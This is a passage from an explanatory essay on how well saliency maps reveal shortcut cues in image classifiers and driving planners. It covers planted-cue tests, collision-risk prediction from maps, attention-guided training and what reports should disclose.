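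They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier. The classifier with a shortcut got a median rating of 3 from people who saw SmoothGrad maps and 4 from people who saw only its predictions. Both medians were the same whether or not people had been told about possible shortcuts. The maps seem to have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier.

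Rare cues are even harder to find. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to give a wrong answer whenever an image contained a certain patch, such as a smiley emoji, and tested 16 attribution methods on images that contained the patch. Most struggled to locate it better than an edge detector could, although it was 64 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image. Outside such a test, an engineer might never see an image containing the cue. The patch appeared in one of every 3,000 training images. If a cue were equally rare on the road, 100 random frames would have a 3% chance of including it, and a 95% chance would take about 9,000 frames.

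Combining many saliency maps helps reveal cues that appear only occasionally but aren't very rare. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, divide each image into named parts and average each part's saliency over the whole dataset. They trained classifiers to tell horses from zebras, with watermarks on some of the zebra images. The watermark stood out in the averages once it was on 15% of the zebra images, while test accuracy stayed fairly stable until 25%. But Hinns and Martens had included "watermark" in the list of 12 parts for the software to find. A similar list for a driving network could include lampposts, shadows and billboards, but the averages would miss anything that nobody thought to list.

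Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute the pessimistic conclusion. For each planted cue, they trained 100 image classifiers to use it and 100 not to. They then trained another network to distinguish the two groups by their integrated gradients maps. On classifiers it had not seen, this network was right 72% to 83% of the time for one set of simple shapes and at least 98% of the time for another. On the second set, it did almost as well with images from unrelated classes that lacked the cue, although their maps showed nothing a person would notice.

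So the maps can contain more information about shortcuts than people can see. However, the detecting network had learned from 70 classifiers with the same shortcut it was meant to detect. To build a similar detector for PilotNet's lampposts, NVIDIA would have needed to know about the shortcut already and to have dozens of networks known to use it.

Newer methods also require the user to name a suspected shortcut first. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) compares the audited classifier's maps with those of two other classifiers. One predicts the suspected attribute, and the other learned the original task from data balanced for that attribute. A region counts as a shortcut region if the audited classifier's map resembles the attribute predictor's there, after allowing for what the balanced classifier's map marks. The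 method then groups images with similar patterns so that averaging doesn't hide a shortcut found in only a small subset. A driving engineer who suspected that a network depended on wet roads could use this method to study that dependence.

*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) reports the kind of error rates needed for the calculation. For classifiers that take both images and text, its method detected 81% of planted text shortcuts, with false alarm rates of 4.4% and 6.7% on two datasets. These rates come from pools of at most 15 inputs per group and apply to single predictions, not whole networks.

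Saliency maps have sometimes exposed shortcuts that no experimenter planted. In the best-known case, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) grouped heatmaps of a horse classifier and found that it relied on a watermark present in about a fifth of the horse photographs. Successes like this don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many other shortcuts the same maps missed.

### Predicting a planner's errors

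A map can also be useful without identifying any particular cue. Yang and colleagues reduce each six-camera map to three numbers and use them to predict when a planner will go wrong. The first is entropy, which is low when a few pixels have most of the attribution. The second measures how widely the attribution spreads within each camera view, and the third measures how unevenly it is divided among the cameras. A simple statistical model combines the three into a risk score.

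On the nuScenes validation scenes, the score predicted collisions with an average AUROC of 0.77 across UniAD, GenAD and BridgeAD. On average, a randomly chosen case with a collision scored higher than one without a collision 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With RISE maps, the average AUROC was 0.67.

Yang and colleagues checked whether the maps merely reflected how crowded the scene was. A model using the number of visible objects and their layout reached an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.64. They also fitted the risk score on 80% of the scenes and tested it on the rest, over 20 random splits, and its average AUROC stayed between 0.76 and 0.78 for each planner. Adding the map statistics to ten further controls, including the car's speed and the number of approaching vehicles, raised the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.80 on BridgeAD and from 0.69 to 0.79 on UniAD.

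On GenAD, the increase was from 0.48 to 0.77, but the ten-control model was probably a poor baseline there, since it did worse than chance while the car's speed alone reached 0.65. When the researchers predicted path error instead of collisions on UniAD, speed had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the error, compared with 0.30 for the three map statistics combined. The statistics still added information.

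The risk score can be treated as a diagnostic test that flags the tenth of held-out cases with the highest scores. Of the flagged cases, 40% to 42% were also in the tenth with the largest path errors. A flag therefore raised the chance of a large error from 10% to about 40%, and the absence of a flag lowered it to between 6% and 7%. The score is useful for choosing which scenes to inspect, but most flags were false alarms and most of the worst errors went unflagged.

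These results are all open-loop, meaning that the planner produced paths from recorded images but never drove the car. A "collision" means that the planned path overlapped another object's recorded position. Other road users couldn't react, and the planner couldn't correct itself in the next frame. Even the fastest version of the method took from about three to 21 minutes per case, depending on the planner, which is too slow to warn a moving car. Yang and colleagues caution against treating an AUROC of 0.77 as a safety certificate.

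The result also doesn't show that the maps explain the planners' decisions. Mirroring every camera's map from left to right would leave all three statistics, and therefore the predicted risk, unchanged. But a map that had marked a cyclist on the right would now mark a parked car or empty pavement on the left. Even a perfectly faithful map might be useless for predicting risk, because it might mark the lead car in every frame, including those in which the planner misjudges the car's distance.

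Yang and colleagues' own maps performed better and also beat RISE on masking tests, which suggests that faithfulness may help prediction. A third method, EAGLE, did better still on most masking tests, but the researchers did not use its maps to predict risk. The link would be more convincing if EAGLE's maps predicted collisions with a score above 0.77.

### Networks trained to produce the right map

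Some developers train a driving network so that its attention matches objects they have chosen. Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, did this with CIL++, a network that steers and accelerates from three camera images in the CARLA simulator. They had found its ordinary activation maps unreadable even when it drove perfectly. Their training objective is

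L = λ_act · L_act + λ_att · L_att,

where L_act is the error in steering and acceleration, L_att is the mismatch between the attention in one transformer layer and a mask, and the two λ values set their relative weight. The mask marks vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, signs, lane markings and road borders, up to a certain distance from the car.

The guided networks drove better, especially when training data were scarce, so the extra objective, L_att, probably changed more than the maps. But L_att is lowest when the attention matches the mask, regardless of what the steering depends on. A map that highlights pedestrians after this training shows that the training worked, but it is much weaker evidence that the network brakes for them.

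The network can still use parts of the image that receive little weight in the guided attention. Porres and colleagues guide attention only in the last of four transformer layers. By then, the position that shows a car may already contain information that earlier layers took from a billboard. The network also averages the features from all image positions before it computes the steering, including positions that receive little attention. In language models, researchers have found very different attention weights that give almost the same output. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reviews the resulting dispute about whether attention explains decisions and finds it unresolved.

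*FocusDrive* (2026) extends the approach to a driving model that reasons in words. The model describes an object, refers to its location in the image, and continues reasoning towards a plan. Its training examples were screened automatically and then reviewed by people. One of its tasks is to predict where human drivers look, which measures how plausible the model's focus is but doesn't show which parts of the image its plan depends on.

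Guided training can also invalidate error rates measured on ordinary networks. Suppose it makes the attention map look clean for 95% of networks, whether or not they have a shortcut. The method then flags 5% of both groups, so neither a flag nor a clean map changes the 10% prior probability of a shortcut. An independent check has to measure the network's plan. The engineer can remove a marked pedestrian and an unmarked billboard in turn, and compare each change in the plan with the noise floor. Running the same scenes on a network trained without the extra objective would show whether the guidance changed what the network relies on or only where its attention goes.

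### What a tested map can support

A map is most useful for finding a suspect cue to test. In the original example, the engineer could follow up the 250 flags with removal tests. If the tests confirm 90% of the real shortcuts and wrongly confirm 5% of the false alarms, 72 networks remain, and 63 of them (88%) have a shortcut. The engineer has then tested a quarter of the networks but missed 37 of the 100 shortcuts.

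Recorded data can narrow the list of suspected cues before anyone edits an image. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers using examples that contain a suspected cue but lack the label it usually accompanies. If the classifier still predicts that label unusually often, the cue goes on to a counterfactual test. For a yellow roadside sign, the equivalent is to check whether the network brakes in frames where the sign is present but the driver didn't brake.

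Saliency maps are weaker at refuting a claimed dependence than at confirming one. If an engineer is 90% sure that a network brakes for the lead car, and the map doesn't mark the car, the network may still be using it. With a method that misses 30% of the objects a network uses and leaves unmarked 80% of those it doesn't use, the chance that the network uses the car is still 77%. Even a score of exactly zero doesn't prove that the network ignores the car. Bilodeau and colleagues criticize a clinical-trial study for treating Shapley values near zero as proof that certain eligibility rules had no effect, which doesn't follow in general. Removing the car, alone and together with any redundant cue, is a much better test. A claim that the network uses *only* the lane lines is easier to refute, because one confirmed dependence on something else, such as a lamppost, disproves it.

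A saliency map is weakest as evidence that a network has no shortcut. The 4% in the example applies only to shortcuts like the planted ones, and only in frames that contain the cue. The cue must also have a location in the image, which a change in overall brightness does not.

### What to disclose

Anyone who offers a saliency map as evidence should disclose enough for another engineer to repeat the calculation:

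- The exact network version, including the training run, and whether training guided its attention.
- The target scalar with its sign and units, such as the sideways position two seconds ahead, and which candidate path it belongs to.
- The method's settings: baseline, layer, number of samples, random seeds, and whether the heatmap shows signed or absolute scores.
- How the engineer chose the frames and what counted as a flag. Picking five striking images out of 10,000 makes any error rate meaningless.
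- Every test run on this network, including failures, with the similarity measure or noise floor for each.
- The detection and false alarm rates, with the number of networks behind them and a description of the planted cues. If nobody has measured them, the report should call them unknown.
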